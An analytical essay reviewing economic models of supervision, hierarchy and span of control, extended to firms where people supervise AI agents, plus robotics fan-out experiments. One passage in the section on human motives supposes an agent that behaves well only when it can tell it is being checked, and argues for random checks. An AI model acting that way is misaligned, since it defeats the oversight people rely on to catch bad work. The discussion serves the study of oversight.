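Williamson's model assumes that control is lost but doesn't explain why. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to explain it through idleness. In their model, workers would rather not work, so a supervisor checks them at random and docks the pay of only those caught idle. An owner who supervises everyone in person can hire only so many workers, because each additional worker makes all of them less likely to be checked, and they work less.

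Calvo and Wellisz found that the problem of supervision need not get worse with each added level, even though supervisors have to be supervised too. Suppose a full day's work produces goods worth 100, and an owner who supervises a group of the best size earns 300 after wages. The firm can turn those workers into supervisors and give each a group of the same kind. For every full day spent supervising, it gives up 100 in output and gains 300. The new supervisors are as likely to be checked as they were as workers, so they work just as hard. The owner can repeat the step at the next level, and nothing in the model stops the firm from growing.

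The result depends on employees not knowing when they are being watched. If they know, loss of control may limit the size of the firm, according to Calvo and Wellisz. Employees would work only while watched, so each hour of work would need an hour of supervision, which would itself need an hour of supervision from the level above. The owner would have to put in as many hours as all the workers together, and a hierarchy would add nothing.

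A safety rule could accidentally recreate this case. A firm where people approve every decision can make more decisions by adding approvers. But if every approval also needs approval from the next supervisor up, all decisions must go through the person at the top, and the firm can make only as many as that person can approve, however many approvers it adds. Checking the approvers at random instead would avoid this ceiling.

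A second approval can still be worthwhile for some decisions. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) describes a 1986 model by Sah and Stiglitz in which reviewers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. For example, if two reviewers each pass 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently, requiring both to approve lets through 81% of good projects and only 4% of bad ones. The second approval gives no protection if both reviewers approve everything they see.

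Mookherjee reports that the Calvo and Wellisz result holds in two later models, one where the owner judges supervisors by their workers' output and another where neighboring supervisors cross-check each other. It may fail if supervisors and workers collude. The economist Saikat Datta sketches an example in which an owner catches collusion when audits at successive levels disagree. Disagreement becomes less likely as the firm grows, which limits the firm's size.

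Qian's *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (1994) combines these ideas with Williamson's. In the model, every manager's effort multiplies the output of the workers below. If people can only work fully or not at all, everyone works fully and the firm can grow without limit, as Calvo and Wellisz found. If people can choose any level of effort but never quite reach the maximum, each level of the hierarchy multiplies output by a number below one.

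Economists disagree about whether Qian's model limits the size of a firm. Mookherjee reads it as setting a limit, because the product of effort across all levels shrinks toward zero. Goubko and Mishin read it as showing that profit keeps rising with size, though ever more slowly. The shrinking product doesn't by itself limit size, because the number of workers grows at the same time. Goubko and Mishin also report that the best span in the model is always above about 2.7. With a span of three, total output would keep growing as long as each level retained more than a third of what it received. Qian's result therefore looks more like diminishing returns than a ceiling, unless effort becomes very low. Mookherjee's stronger objection is that the model doesn't explain why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its effect on the people supervised.

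In Goubko and Mishin's own model, the firm has a size limit if the cost of controlling a unit rises more than in proportion to the unit's size, and may have none otherwise. Managers' pay covers this cost, and the studies Goubko and Mishin cite find that pay rises with the size of the unit to a power between 0.2 and 0.4. A manager of a unit ten times as large would therefore earn only about 1.6 to 2.5 times as much. On these figures the condition for a limit is far from met, although they say that reasonable values of the other quantities in the model allow both cases.

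### Why more people cannot remove delay

Managers also take time to read, and a decision that needs information from the whole firm has to wait until they have read it. Roy Radner studied this delay in 1993, and Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont did so in 1994. In both models everyone has the same goal, so only the time spent reading and reporting matters.

Suppose a firm must add four numbers before it can decide, and reading a number or a colleague's subtotal takes one minute. Garicano and Prat compare three ways to organize this work. The second follows Bolton and Dewatripont, and the third follows Radner.

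| Arrangement | Minutes until the total is ready | Minutes of work | Minutes until the next batch can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads all four numbers | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two assistants read two each, and a manager reads both subtotals | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| An assistant reads two while the manager reads two, and the manager then reads the assistant's subtotal | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Bolton and Dewatripont's arrangement handles twice as many batches as one person can, but each total still takes four minutes. Radner's arrangement saves a minute by keeping the manager busy with raw figures. This is why people at the top of his hierarchies do some of the basic reading themselves.

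With more numbers, extra people save a great deal of time at first. One person needs 1,024 minutes to add 1,024 numbers. Thirty-two people can read 32 numbers each in 32 minutes and then combine their subtotals in pairs. Each round of pairing takes a minute and halves the number of subtotals, so they reach a single total after five more minutes, or 37 in all. With 512 people the job takes 11 minutes. More people can't shorten this, because a minute of reading can at most double how many numbers anyone's subtotal includes. Each doubling of the firm's information adds a minute to this minimum.

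The effect of delay on returns to scale depends on how much the firm loses by waiting. A firm that can start new batches while old ones are in progress loses no capacity to delay, and if its decisions also keep their value, it loses nothing. Suppose instead that a decision loses 2% of its value with each minute of waiting, and that output grows in proportion to the information the firm uses. Each doubling of the firm adds a minute of waiting, so it multiplies output by 1.96 instead of 2. Output is again a power function of firm size, with an exponent of about 0.97, and it grows without limit.

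A deadline does create a limit, because a decision due in ten minutes can draw on at most 512 numbers, no matter who reads them. The firm can still expand by splitting into parts that decide separately, but it loses any benefit of deciding jointly. Garicano and Prat describe work by Timothy Van Zandt in which conditions change while managers are still reading. They report that firms in this setting should remove layers as their surroundings become less stable, since a perfect summary of old facts is of little use.

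Delay also affects the span. In Keren and Levhari (1979), *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, a firm minimizes the wages of its managers plus the cost of slow decisions, and reducing one can raise the other. Suppose a supervisor briefs subordinates one at a time, for a minute each, and each then briefs the next level. With spans of 10, instructions reach a million workers in six steps and 60 minutes, and the firm needs 111,111 supervisors. With spans of 100, they take three steps and 300 minutes, but the firm needs only 10,101. If supervisors could brief a hundred people as clearly as ten, and 90% of an instruction survived each step, the wide spans would also deliver 73% of it instead of 53%.

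Keren and Levhari find that spans should widen toward the bottom. A thousand workers could have 20 supervisors with 50 workers each, or 50 supervisors with 20 each. With one person at the top, both arrangements take 70 minutes in the briefing example, but the first needs 30 fewer supervisors. When only speed matters, this saving is irrelevant and the best spans are equal at all levels. They think this may be why armies have more uniform spans than businesses.

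*Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (Patacconi, 2009) adds the work of dividing tasks so that subordinates don't duplicate each other's work. A task of size *M* grows to *M* × *D*, where *D* is at least 1 and falls as the manager spends more time planning. *D* rises when two agents in a fleet fix the same fault, or ten research the same question. Greater urgency leads to more levels and narrower spans in Keren and Levhari's model, but in Patacconi's it can lead to fewer levels and wider spans if workers gain enough from specializing. So it isn't clear in general whether a firm in a hurry should add or remove supervisors.

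Software agents shorten some of these waits. A single message can reach a million agents as quickly as it reaches one, so the common part of a briefing takes the same time for any span. Briefing each agent on its own task still takes time, and so does planning who does what.

### Which limits come from human motives

Garicano and Prat separate organizations' problems into those caused by people wanting different things and those that remain when everybody wants the same thing. In *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, Patacconi (2005) sorts earlier work on loss of control in a similar way. He puts Williamson's work under lost information, and that of Qian and of Calvo and Wellisz under shirking.

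AI tools avoid part of the cost of shirking because they need no extra pay to keep working when they are watched less. In Qian's model, a supervisor with twice as many subordinates watches each half as often, so the firm must pay each twice as much to get the same effort, which makes a wide span expensive. *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) derives a limit on firm size from managers who know more than the owner about what the firm can do and who keep some of the profit for themselves. The loss depends on the length of the hierarchy. An AI agent that wants nothing for itself has no reason to bargain over profits, but it may still have information that the supervisor lacks.

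Supervisors still need to check for bad work, whatever its cause, and unpredictable checks may catch an agent's bad work as well as a person's. If an agent behaved well only when it could tell that someone was checking, its supervisor would face the bad case in Calvo and Wellisz's model, whether or not the agent had a motive in any human sense.

The people in such an organization still have their own motives. A supervisor who approves an agent's work without reading it is shirking, and each extra layer of human managers adds more people for somebody to check. In 1986 Jean Tirole modeled a supervisor who can hide evidence from the owner in return for a bribe from the worker. Mookherjee explains that the owner prevents this partly by rewarding the supervisor for disclosing the evidence. Agents under a tool restriction presumably wouldn't offer bribes, but a supervisor whose bonus depends on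 the fleet's output would have a similar reason to hide the agents' mistakes. Rewarding the supervisor for disclosing those mistakes might help.

Williamson's lost information and Radner's reading time don't depend on anyone's motives, so they apply to both people and machines, though at different speeds. If agents did all the adding in the 1,024-number example, they might finish in seconds, and nearly all the delay would be the time a person takes to read one report. That report could be exact because it gives a sum. If the agents were instead combining a thousand accounts of how tasks went, each account would go through ten rounds of summarizing. The person would see about 90% of what mattered if every round kept 99% of it, and about 35% if every round kept 90%.

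## What the models predict when workers or advisers are AI

Economists built these theories for firms staffed by people, and since 2025 several have added AI to them, either as workers whom people supervise or as advisers. In most of the new models, human time is the scarce input. The models differ in whether AI widens a supervisor's span at once, only after narrowing it, or only up to a limit.

### Plentiful computing, scarce people

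*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) starts from Garicano's knowledge hierarchy. People differ in what they know, and a person with knowledge *z* can solve a share *z* of all problems. Firms have at most two layers, so a worker who can't solve a problem can ask only one solver. AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge, and each agent can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do.

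This allows five kinds of firm. A person can work alone, and so can an AI agent. A person can supervise other people or a team of agents, and an agent can answer questions from a team of people. No firm puts AI in both layers, because the AI solver would have no more knowledge than the AI workers.

The most important assumption is that there is more computing power than people can use. Ide and Talamàs defend it by pointing to two centuries of growth in computing and to an estimate that current AI models work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Once people have taken on all the agents they want, the remaining agents work alone, and each solves a share *z* of its problems. This sets the rent on an agent at the value of what it produces alone. Ide and Talamàs also assume that there are always more problems worth solving than people and agents to solve them. Without this second assumption, everybody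 who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, although the most knowledgeable people still supervise.

In the paper's numerical examples, knowledge is spread evenly across the population and the helping cost *h* is 1/2, so answering a question takes half as long as a worker spends on a problem. By Garicano's formula, a person can supervise about 3.5 agents that solve 42.5% of problems alone, or about 13 agents that solve 85%. With *h* at 0.05, these spans would be ten times larger, about 35 and 133.

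In this model, the wider span doesn't make the supervisor more useful. A supervisor who can solve every problem raises the output of the 3.5 weaker agents from 1.5 to 3.5 problems per unit of time. The same supervisor raises the output of the 13.3 stronger agents from 11.3 to 13.3. The gain is 2 in both cases because a person can answer 2 questions per unit of time. A supervisor who can solve only 95% of problems adds less as the agents improve (1.8 with the weaker agents, 1.3 with the stronger), because a larger share of the agents' questions are too hard for the supervisor too.

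But this reasoning holds only if the agents are allowed to work without a supervisor. If a rule forbids that, unsupervised agents produce nothing, so all 13.3 solved problems depend on the supervisor.

### Who gets a wider span

In the same example without AI, about 76% of people are workers and 24% are solvers. The least knowledgeable solver has 2 workers, who know nothing and ask about everything. The most knowledgeable solver has about 8.5 workers, because the best solvers are matched with the best workers.

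If AI knows only as much as an ordinary worker, solvers whose workers knew less than the AI gain span, and those whose workers knew more lose it. With AI at 42.5%, the solvers who lose span are the most knowledgeable 7% of the population. The best solver goes from directing 8.5 human workers to directing 3.5 less knowledgeable agents. The solver's income still rises from 1.58 to 2.00, because an agent rents for 0.425 of the value of a solved problem, while each human worker was paid 0.81.

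If AI knows as much as a solver, everybody who remains a solver gets a wider span. With AI at 85%, the best solver's span rises from 8.5 to 13.3. But the share of the population who are solvers falls from 24% to 15%, because AI answers many of the questions that the former solvers used to answer, and they go back to routine work. In this example, only about 5% of people supervise AI agents, and the other solvers supervise people.

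People who stay workers can lose out too, because when AI is at the ordinary worker's level, the best solvers switch to supervising AI agents and human workers get less knowledgeable supervisors. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks in which junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks the juniors used to do.

### AI that may only advise

Ide and Talamàs also analyze "non-autonomous" AI, which can answer people's questions but, for technical or regulatory reasons, can't take on work itself. This is a strict form of tool restriction, close to Karnofsky's tool, which leaves every action to a person.

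They prove that output is lower under this restriction than with autonomous AI, because people have a limited number of questions and some computing power sits idle. They give no figure for the loss, but their example can be solved once we assume an amount of computing power. The table assumes enough to run ten agents per person and shows the number of problems solved per person per unit of time.

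| What AI may do | AI knows 42.5% | AI knows 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Only advise people | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Do the work, if a person handles every question it raises | 2.1 | at least 8.8 |
| Do the work with or without a person | 5.0 | 9.2 |

The third row is an extension that Ide and Talamàs do not consider, in which people who know less than the agents also supervise them. These supervisors can't answer the agents' questions but still have to spend time on them.

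When AI can only advise, output is 86% lower than with unrestricted AI in the first column and 91% lower in the second. Each person can still work on only one problem at a time, so output can never exceed one problem per person, however good the advice. Letting agents work under supervision recovers much of the loss, and nearly all of it in the second column, where each person can supervise 13 agents and has only ten. With a hundred agents per person, unrestricted output would rise to about 86, while supervised output would stop at about 11.5. The output lost by requiring supervision therefore depends on whether people's spans are wide enough to supervise all the agents that the available computing power could run. A restriction that reduces output very little today could reduce it greatly as computers get cheaper, unless spans widen too.

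People's pay doesn't follow output. The table below gives it for two people in the example, with AI at 85%.

| | Person who knows nothing | Person who knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| AI that can also work alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| AI that only advises | 0.85 | 1.24 |

When AI can only give advice, that advice is free, so a person who knows nothing can solve 85% of problems and keep all the proceeds. The expert no longer has cheap agents to supervise, and most of the people who used to need expert help no longer do. Total pay is about 22% higher with advice-only AI than with autonomous AI, although output is a tenth as large. When AI can work alone, most of the output goes to the owners of computing power. The paper leaves open how a government should weigh output against inequality, and the answer presumably also depends on who owns the computers.

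The advice-only rule widens the spans of the remaining human solvers. In the 85% example, they make up under 2% of the population, and each directs from about 7 to more than 100 people. Only workers who can already solve 73% of problems still take questions to a person, so each worker rarely asks.

The 73% cutoff results partly from the model's limit of two layers. A worker who knows nearly as much as the AI would rather ask a person, because the AI probably can't help and the worker can ask only once. With more layers, workers could ask the AI first and then a person. Workers who solve half their problems alone would then bring a person only the 15% of their problems that the AI can't solve, and the person's span would rise from 4 to 13. Ide and Talamàs note that this would let the most knowledgeable people spread their expertise further, but that these people would still do better with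 AI that can also do routine work.

### When somebody has to check the AI

Unlike the AI in that model, the AI that Xu and colleagues study can mistake its wrong answers for right ones, so somebody has to check them. They consider four ways to use such an AI: it does routine tasks that workers check, it helps workers with problems beyond their own knowledge, it answers the questions workers would have put to an expert, or it helps experts answer faster. In all four, they report that the number of workers per expert falls and later recovers, but the causes differ depending on how the firm uses AI.

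The last of the four is AI decision support for a supervisor. Suppose that answering a question takes an expert 0.8 of the time a worker spends on a problem. AI drafts the answer and saves 60% of that time, but one draft in ten is wrong, and the expert must then start again and spend the full 0.8. The average time per question falls by half, to 0.4.

If nothing else changed, each expert could support twice as many workers. But the firm also chooses how much its workers know. As in Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's model, when answers take less expert time, the firm uses workers who know less and ask more. With the wages from one of Xu and colleagues' figures, the span changes as follows.

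| Expert's time per question | Problems workers solve alone | Workers per expert | Workers per expert if the firm kept its old workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (no AI) | 65% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.62 | 50% | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.40 | 33% | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.20 | 16% | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| 0.10 | 8% | 10.9 | 28.6 |

Halving the expert's time per question therefore leaves the span almost unchanged. It also moves decisions up to the experts, who settle about a third of the problems without AI and two-thirds once the time per question has halved.

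The initial narrowing is small here, and the paper's formulas don't always produce it. The span is narrowest when workers solve half of their problems alone. If they solve less than half before AI arrives, the span widens from the start as answers become easier to get. If they solve 90%, the span can fall by almost two-thirds before it recovers. So the narrowing is mainly a prediction about firms that start with very capable workers and replace them with less capable ones.

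It also depends on what knowledge costs. The firm hires people who know less because their wages are lower. If the workers are AI agents, a weaker model may save very little compared with the cost of the supervisor's time, so the firm has much less reason to use one. In that case the last column of the table is probably the better guide.

Checking has a more direct effect when AI answers workers' questions in place of the expert. An expert then reviews every piece of work that relied on the AI's advice. Suppose a review takes 0.3, one answer in ten is wrong, and the other numbers stay the same. Once the AI knows enough to be worth using, the firm adopts it and hires less knowledgeable workers, and the span drops from 3.6 to about 2.1. The span recovers as the AI learns more, but even an AI that could address every problem would bring it only to about 3.8. Ide and Talamàs found that AI advice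 greatly widened the spans of the remaining solvers, but their result differs because nobody checked the advice.

Xu and colleagues also show why the span, which counts workers per expert and leaves out AI, can be a poor measure of what people get done. In one version of their model, AI does the routine tasks and workers check its output. With the parameters from one of their figures and an error rate of 10%, the span dips slightly from 3.4, then reaches 10.6 when AI does 90% of tasks. Over the same range, output per person only a little more than doubles. Checking a task and sometimes redoing it takes a worker 0.48 of the time needed to do it by hand, so output per person can't rise much beyond double, however many tasks the AI does. The span more than triples mostly because the firm needs very few experts once its workers must know enough to check the AI.

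The 0.48 is the main concern for somebody directing software agents, because it would have to be nearer 0.01 for one person to direct a hundred of them.

### A floor under the supervisor's time

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, by Alex Farach of Microsoft, models how a manager's span grows as AI brings the time each subordinate takes down toward the supervision floor. Each subordinate costs the manager a share *c* of the manager's time, and

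$$c = f + \frac{c_0 - f}{1 + \gamma K},$$

where *c*₀ is the cost without AI, *K* is the amount of AI the firm uses, γ is how effective it is, and *f* is the floor. As *K* grows, *c* approaches *f*, so the span, which is at most 1/*c*, approaches 1/*f*.

In one of the paper's illustrations, *c*₀ is 0.3 and the floor *f* is 0.06, so the span starts at 3.3 and approaches 16.7. The span is 11.9 when AI has removed 90% of the removable time, and only 16.0 when it has removed 99%. With no floor, the same improvements would raise it to 33 and then to 333. The floor makes little difference early on. When AI has removed half of the removable time, the span is 5.6 with the floor and 6.7 without it, so a firm whose spans were widening quickly couldn't tell from that whether a floor would eventually limit them.

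These figures are maximums. In the model, every additional subordinate takes attention from the others, and a team of the maximum size does half the work its members could do with perfect coordination. A manager whose floor is 0.06 would get the work of 6.3 people from a team of ten, and of 8.3 from a team of 16.7.

The floor represents important decisions that nobody can easily try out before committing. In Farach's example, a newsroom leaves short, routine items to AI, but an editor still decides whether to publish a disputed story. Choices that are easy to try both ways don't belong in the floor. An engineer who can't decide between two designs for a small program can have agents build both and compare them, which replaces judgment with computing power. The engineer can't test two ways of telling customers about a data leak, so that decision belongs in the floor.

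The time a manager must spend caps the span only if it is needed for each subordinate. A manager who spends an hour of every eight-hour day on a project meeting has an eighth less time for subordinates, so the span is an eighth narrower. But the span can still grow without limit if the time per subordinate keeps falling toward zero.

Farach assumed the floor rather than measuring it. The paper cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues that tested AI models on choices made partway through software and research projects. The models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence had already appeared, and 21.0% of the time when it would appear only after substantial further work. That suggests some decisions are hard for AI, but the scores don't measure how many minutes a manager needs or show that the difficulty will last. Training raised one model's accuracy on unseen engineering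 choices by 17.9 percentage points, and advice from earlier attempts raised an agent's success on a set of tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%. Farach also warns that the paper's own model describes managers of people, and that applying it to supervisors of AI agents would need a separate test of whether decision time grows with each agent.

The September 2026 version of the paper corrects a claim in an earlier version that a floor would leave the main conclusions about inequality unchanged. With no floor, the managers who gain most from AI pull further and further ahead. If all managers have the same floor, they all end up with the same span and, under the paper's pay rule, the same pay. Lasting differences in pay then come only from differences in floors. The best managers' lead is temporary if floors are equal, but it could last a very long time. In one example, the best manager comes within 1%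 of the limit when *K* is about 400, while the least skilled needs *K* to be about 3 million. The units of *K* are arbitrary, but the second figure is about 7,500 times the first.

A firm can also get past the limit on one manager's span by hiring another manager, so the floor only adds to its costs. With *f* at 0.06 and a manager who costs $150,000 a year, each subordinate adds $9,000 a year in supervision, which many firms would pay for a capable agent. Farach gets a hard ceiling only by holding the number of managers fixed. That is a short-run assumption for a single firm, but it is more realistic for a whole country, which would have nobody left to hire once everyone who could supervise was doing so. The floor would then be a hard limit again, at 16.7 agents per supervisor in this illustration.

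### Replacing managers because they are expensive

Spans might widen because of the relative cost of people and AI, as well as the scarcity of a supervisor's time. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) model a firm that fills each position with a person or an AI agent, whichever is cheaper after adding a charge for risk. They conclude that AI can make hierarchies flatter and spans wider, and that middle managers can be especially exposed.

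In this model, each level of managers costs more than the one below it, and the increase is larger in taller firms. If a firm with *D* layers of managers pays each level a premium of *r*₀*D* over the level below, the person at the top costs (1 + *r*₀*D*)^*D* times as much as a line worker. With *r*₀ at 0.1, that is 3.8 times in a firm with four layers and 2.2 times in a firm with three, and removing a layer lowers the cost of everybody above it.

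With fewer layers, a firm of the same size needs wider spans. A firm with 10,000 line workers and four layers of managers needs a span of 10. With three layers it needs a span of about 21.5, and fewer than half as many managers. In these formulas, a manager's cost depends on the manager's level and the height of the firm, not on the number of subordinates, and a manager with 21 subordinates runs out of time no sooner than one with ten. The formulas leave out what limits the span in the other models, so I would treat the wider spans as what a firm would like to have, not as evidence that its managers could cope.

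Banerjee and Singh mainly assume that an AI's cost grows no faster with its capability than a person's pay grows with skill. If it grows more slowly, AI is cheaper above some skill level, and the most skilled line workers are the ones to replace. They admit that other assumptions would give other results.

A tool restriction could enter the model through the charge for risk, which has separate parts for unreliability, legal and regulatory exposure, and damage to reputation. A law that punished unsupervised use of AI would raise the legal part, perhaps enough that firms would prefer people in roles where AI was cheaper to run. Firms would keep people where the penalty was large compared with the saving, so the law would have to get stricter as AI got cheaper to have the same effect.

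### Where the disagreements come from

Whether AI narrows spans before it widens them depends on whether the firm changes who does the work. In Farach's model, managers keep subordinates who need as much help as before, so anything that saves the manager time widens the span. In the decision-support case of Xu and colleagues, the firm hires people who know less, and their need for more help uses up the time saved. In Ide and Talamàs's model, spans narrow because the best solvers replace good human workers with weaker but cheaper agents.

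The span of control has a ceiling only if every subordinate still takes some human time, however capable it becomes. In the model of Ide and Talamàs, an agent that solves a problem takes up none of the supervisor's time, so the span grows without limit as agents come closer to solving everything. Farach's floor on human time per subordinate rules this out, and so does a rule that people must check each result. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, but better tests could make checking faster, while the floor is by definition the time that doesn't shrink.

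The models differ on who is most exposed because they make different assumptions about how much AI can know. Ide and Talamàs assume AI knows less than the best people, who therefore always have something to add. If AI knew everything, even the best people would lose. Banerjee and Singh assume a firm can buy a more capable AI for a modest extra cost, so in their model skill makes a worker more expensive without offering the same protection.

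A tool restriction seems to reduce output greatly or hardly at all, depending on what it forbids. If AI can only advise, output remains tied to the number of people working, whereas AI that works under supervision multiplies output by roughly the span, until the fleet is larger than people can supervise. The span depends on *h*, *z*, checking time and the floor, and none of these four models includes a measurement of any of them.

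## Experiments in which one operator supervises several machines

Robotics engineers faced the same question as the economists, and they could test their answers on people. In the early 2000s, a group at Brigham Young University asked how many robots one person could keep usefully busy in a search, a number they called fan-out. To find it, they measured how long a robot works without attention and how long a person takes to set it going again.

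### How fan-out works

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its work drops below an acceptable standard. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with the share of the operator's time that one robot takes, which is *IT*/(*IT* + *NT*). Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into all of the operator's time:

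$$FO = \frac{IT + NT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

If a robot runs alone for 30 seconds and then takes the operator 10 seconds to redirect, it uses a quarter of the operator's time, so the operator can handle four. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that the operator can redirect three other robots while the first runs alone. They treat the result of this calculation as an upper bound.

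This is Garicano's span formula in different units. An agent that solves a share *z* of its problems alone handles an average of 1/(1 − *z*) problems between requests for help, and each request takes *h* of the supervisor's time. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)). With *z* at 0.8 and *h* at 0.05, neglect time is 5, interaction time is 0.05, and the ratio is 100. The engineers' formula gives 101 because it also counts the robot that stands idle while the operator deals with it. One extra robot makes little difference at that scale, but a good deal to an operator who can manage only three.

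Fan-out also depends on what level of performance is acceptable. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students steer simulated robots through mazes, then diverted them to a second robot or to mental arithmetic to measure how the first robot performed unattended. After half a minute, a robot following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40% of its capacity, while robots that needed a joystick or an instruction at each turn were at or near zero. An operator who wants more than 40% from each waypoint robot must return to it sooner, and can therefore run fewer of them.

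Crandall and colleagues then checked whether measurements on one kind of robot predict how a team will do. They measured the two times with 13 people and had 24 others run teams of three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex ones with the cruder controls, people finished much faster than predicted because they parked robots in different parts of the maze and moved one only when a target appeared nearby. The formula assumes that no robot can do another's work, so it may underestimate a team's performance when one can.

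### Racing robots

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the formula with races. Eight people at identical computers, each with 18 simulated robots, competed for cash prizes to find ten targets in a maze. In an earlier round without prizes, some paid volunteers had made little effort, and fan-out was lower. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, others bounced off and tried again, and the most capable planned a route around obstacles within sensor range. The table gives the average number of robots each person kept moving.

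| Robot | Many obstacles (35% of the maze) | Fewer obstacles (22%) | Many obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off them | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans around them | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

No participant needed all 18 robots. The planning robots allowed a larger fan-out because they ran longer between commands, and the effort of each interaction, which Olsen and Wood calculated from the other two measurements, was about the same for all three kinds of robot. A smaller display, which made people scroll around the maze, raised that effort by 25% to 46%.

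Another race varied the robots' speed. When the simplest robots went three times as fast, the number that a person kept moving fell from 2.5 to 0.9. The ground they covered, measured roughly as the number of moving robots times their speed, hardly changed, as the span formula implies for faster AI agents. But the bouncing robots covered about 80% more ground at five times the speed, partly because people with fewer robots to keep track of spent less effort on each.

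Olsen and Wood had first tried to measure neglect time without an operator, by placing a robot at random and timing how long it made progress. The results were consistently too high. In the videotapes, people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and because they didn't trust the robots, they gave them shorter errands than the robots could have managed. Tests of how long an AI agent can work alone would probably overstate a supervisor's span in the same way.

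### Why each extra robot can cost more than the last

Both formulas treat the time per interaction as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich argue that it rises with the number of robots. They divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, getting reacquainted with its situation, planning what it should do, and giving it instructions. Choosing and getting reacquainted both take longer when there are more robots. They suspect that getting reacquainted sets the limit on fan-out however capable the robots become, which would make it a good candidate for the supervision floor.

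A small change of this kind has a large effect. Suppose robots run for 300 seconds and each interaction takes 10 seconds, so fan-out is 31. If every robot adds one second to every interaction, fan-out drops to about 14. Making the robots run four times as long would raise it only back to about 31, whereas the original formula gives 121.

The evidence that effort rises with the number of robots is mixed. In the race with bouncing robots, effort per interaction was about 40% higher when people had four or five robots moving than when they had one or two. But effort was no higher with nine planning robots than with two simple ones, perhaps because the planning robots took over part of the problem-solving. None of these races tested fleets as large as those that owners of software agents have in mind.

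### Four drones and the problems nobody noticed

The races count robots that are moving, but a drone operator must also notice when a drone needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured how much this reduces the number of drones one operator can control. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) In earlier simulations they cite, one operator could control one to twelve air vehicles, depending on how much the vehicles did by themselves.

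Cummings and Mitchell trained 12 people, most of them student or serving officers, for 90 to 120 minutes. Each then supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defenses, in two sessions of 30 minutes. The drones flew their own routes, and the operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened, which was seven times in the easier session and 13 in the harder one. The researchers recorded three kinds of delay. A drone could wait while the operator worked out what to do, while the operator was busy with another drone, or while the operator had not realized that anything was wrong.

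Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Typically an operator forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a danger zone. Cummings and Mitchell counted a delay as unnoticed only when the operator was doing nothing else, so these delays didn't come from a lack of time. Garicano's formula leaves such delays out because it assumes that stuck workers always ask for help.

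Cummings and Mitchell add the queues and the unnoticed delays, *WT*, to the interaction time:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

For example, a drone that runs for 300 seconds and takes 60 seconds to redirect gives a fan-out of 6. If it also waits 60 seconds before the operator attends to it, fan-out is 3.5. With the delays measured in the harder session, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on what help the computer gave the operator.

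These capacities are calculated rather than observed, because every operator supervised four drones throughout. The formula also counts unnoticed delays as the operator's work, so the result reflects inattention more than how many drones an operator has time to supervise. Cummings and Mitchell present it as an upper limit and warn that the group was too small to support general conclusions. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, fitting a mission of several hours into half an hour. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom, like overload, can lower awareness, but an operator has little chance to get bored in 30 minutes.

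They also cite studies in which performance drops significantly once operators are busy more than 70% of the time. If that holds for people who supervise AI agents, a theoretical span of 100 agents would be 70 in practice. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several operators working together, and their simulation suggests that operators may perform better when they work below their maximum capacity.

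### When help from the computer helps

The same experiment varied the decision support, with three people at each level. The most basic version showed the schedule as a table of text, and the next drew it as a colored timeline, which made clashes between drones easy to see. Another version also highlighted periods on the timeline when several drones would need the operator at once, and recommended moving one of the deadlines. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell call this management by exception, although here the operator sees every case.

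Operators spent less time on each problem with both of the more automated versions, but only the version that acted by itself seems to have left them with more capacity. In the harder session, operators who were given recommendations had significantly longer queues and took longer to notice problems than those whose computer fired for them. They had about as much queuing as operators with the plain table.

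This happened because operators spent the time between problems adjusting the schedule to clear the computer's warnings about upcoming busy periods. Each recommended change fixed one clash but sometimes created another, so there was usually something left to adjust. Meanwhile, drones that needed attention didn't get it. Having the computer take over the firing avoided this, but it didn't solve the problem of noticing when a drone needed attention, and predicted capacity still fell by 36%.

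Computers can also choose which machine the operator should look at next. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a guard who watches security cameras. If the system shows each camera in turn, the guard spends no effort on choosing but will probably miss a fast intruder. If it shows the camera with the most movement, the guard sees intruders on calm nights, but in a storm sees waving trees instead. Similarly, a system that sent the operator to the robot making the least progress would keep returning to one with a broken wheel, which the operator should abandon. The operator may also take longer to work out what is happening at a machine the system has chosen, because they don't know why it was picked.

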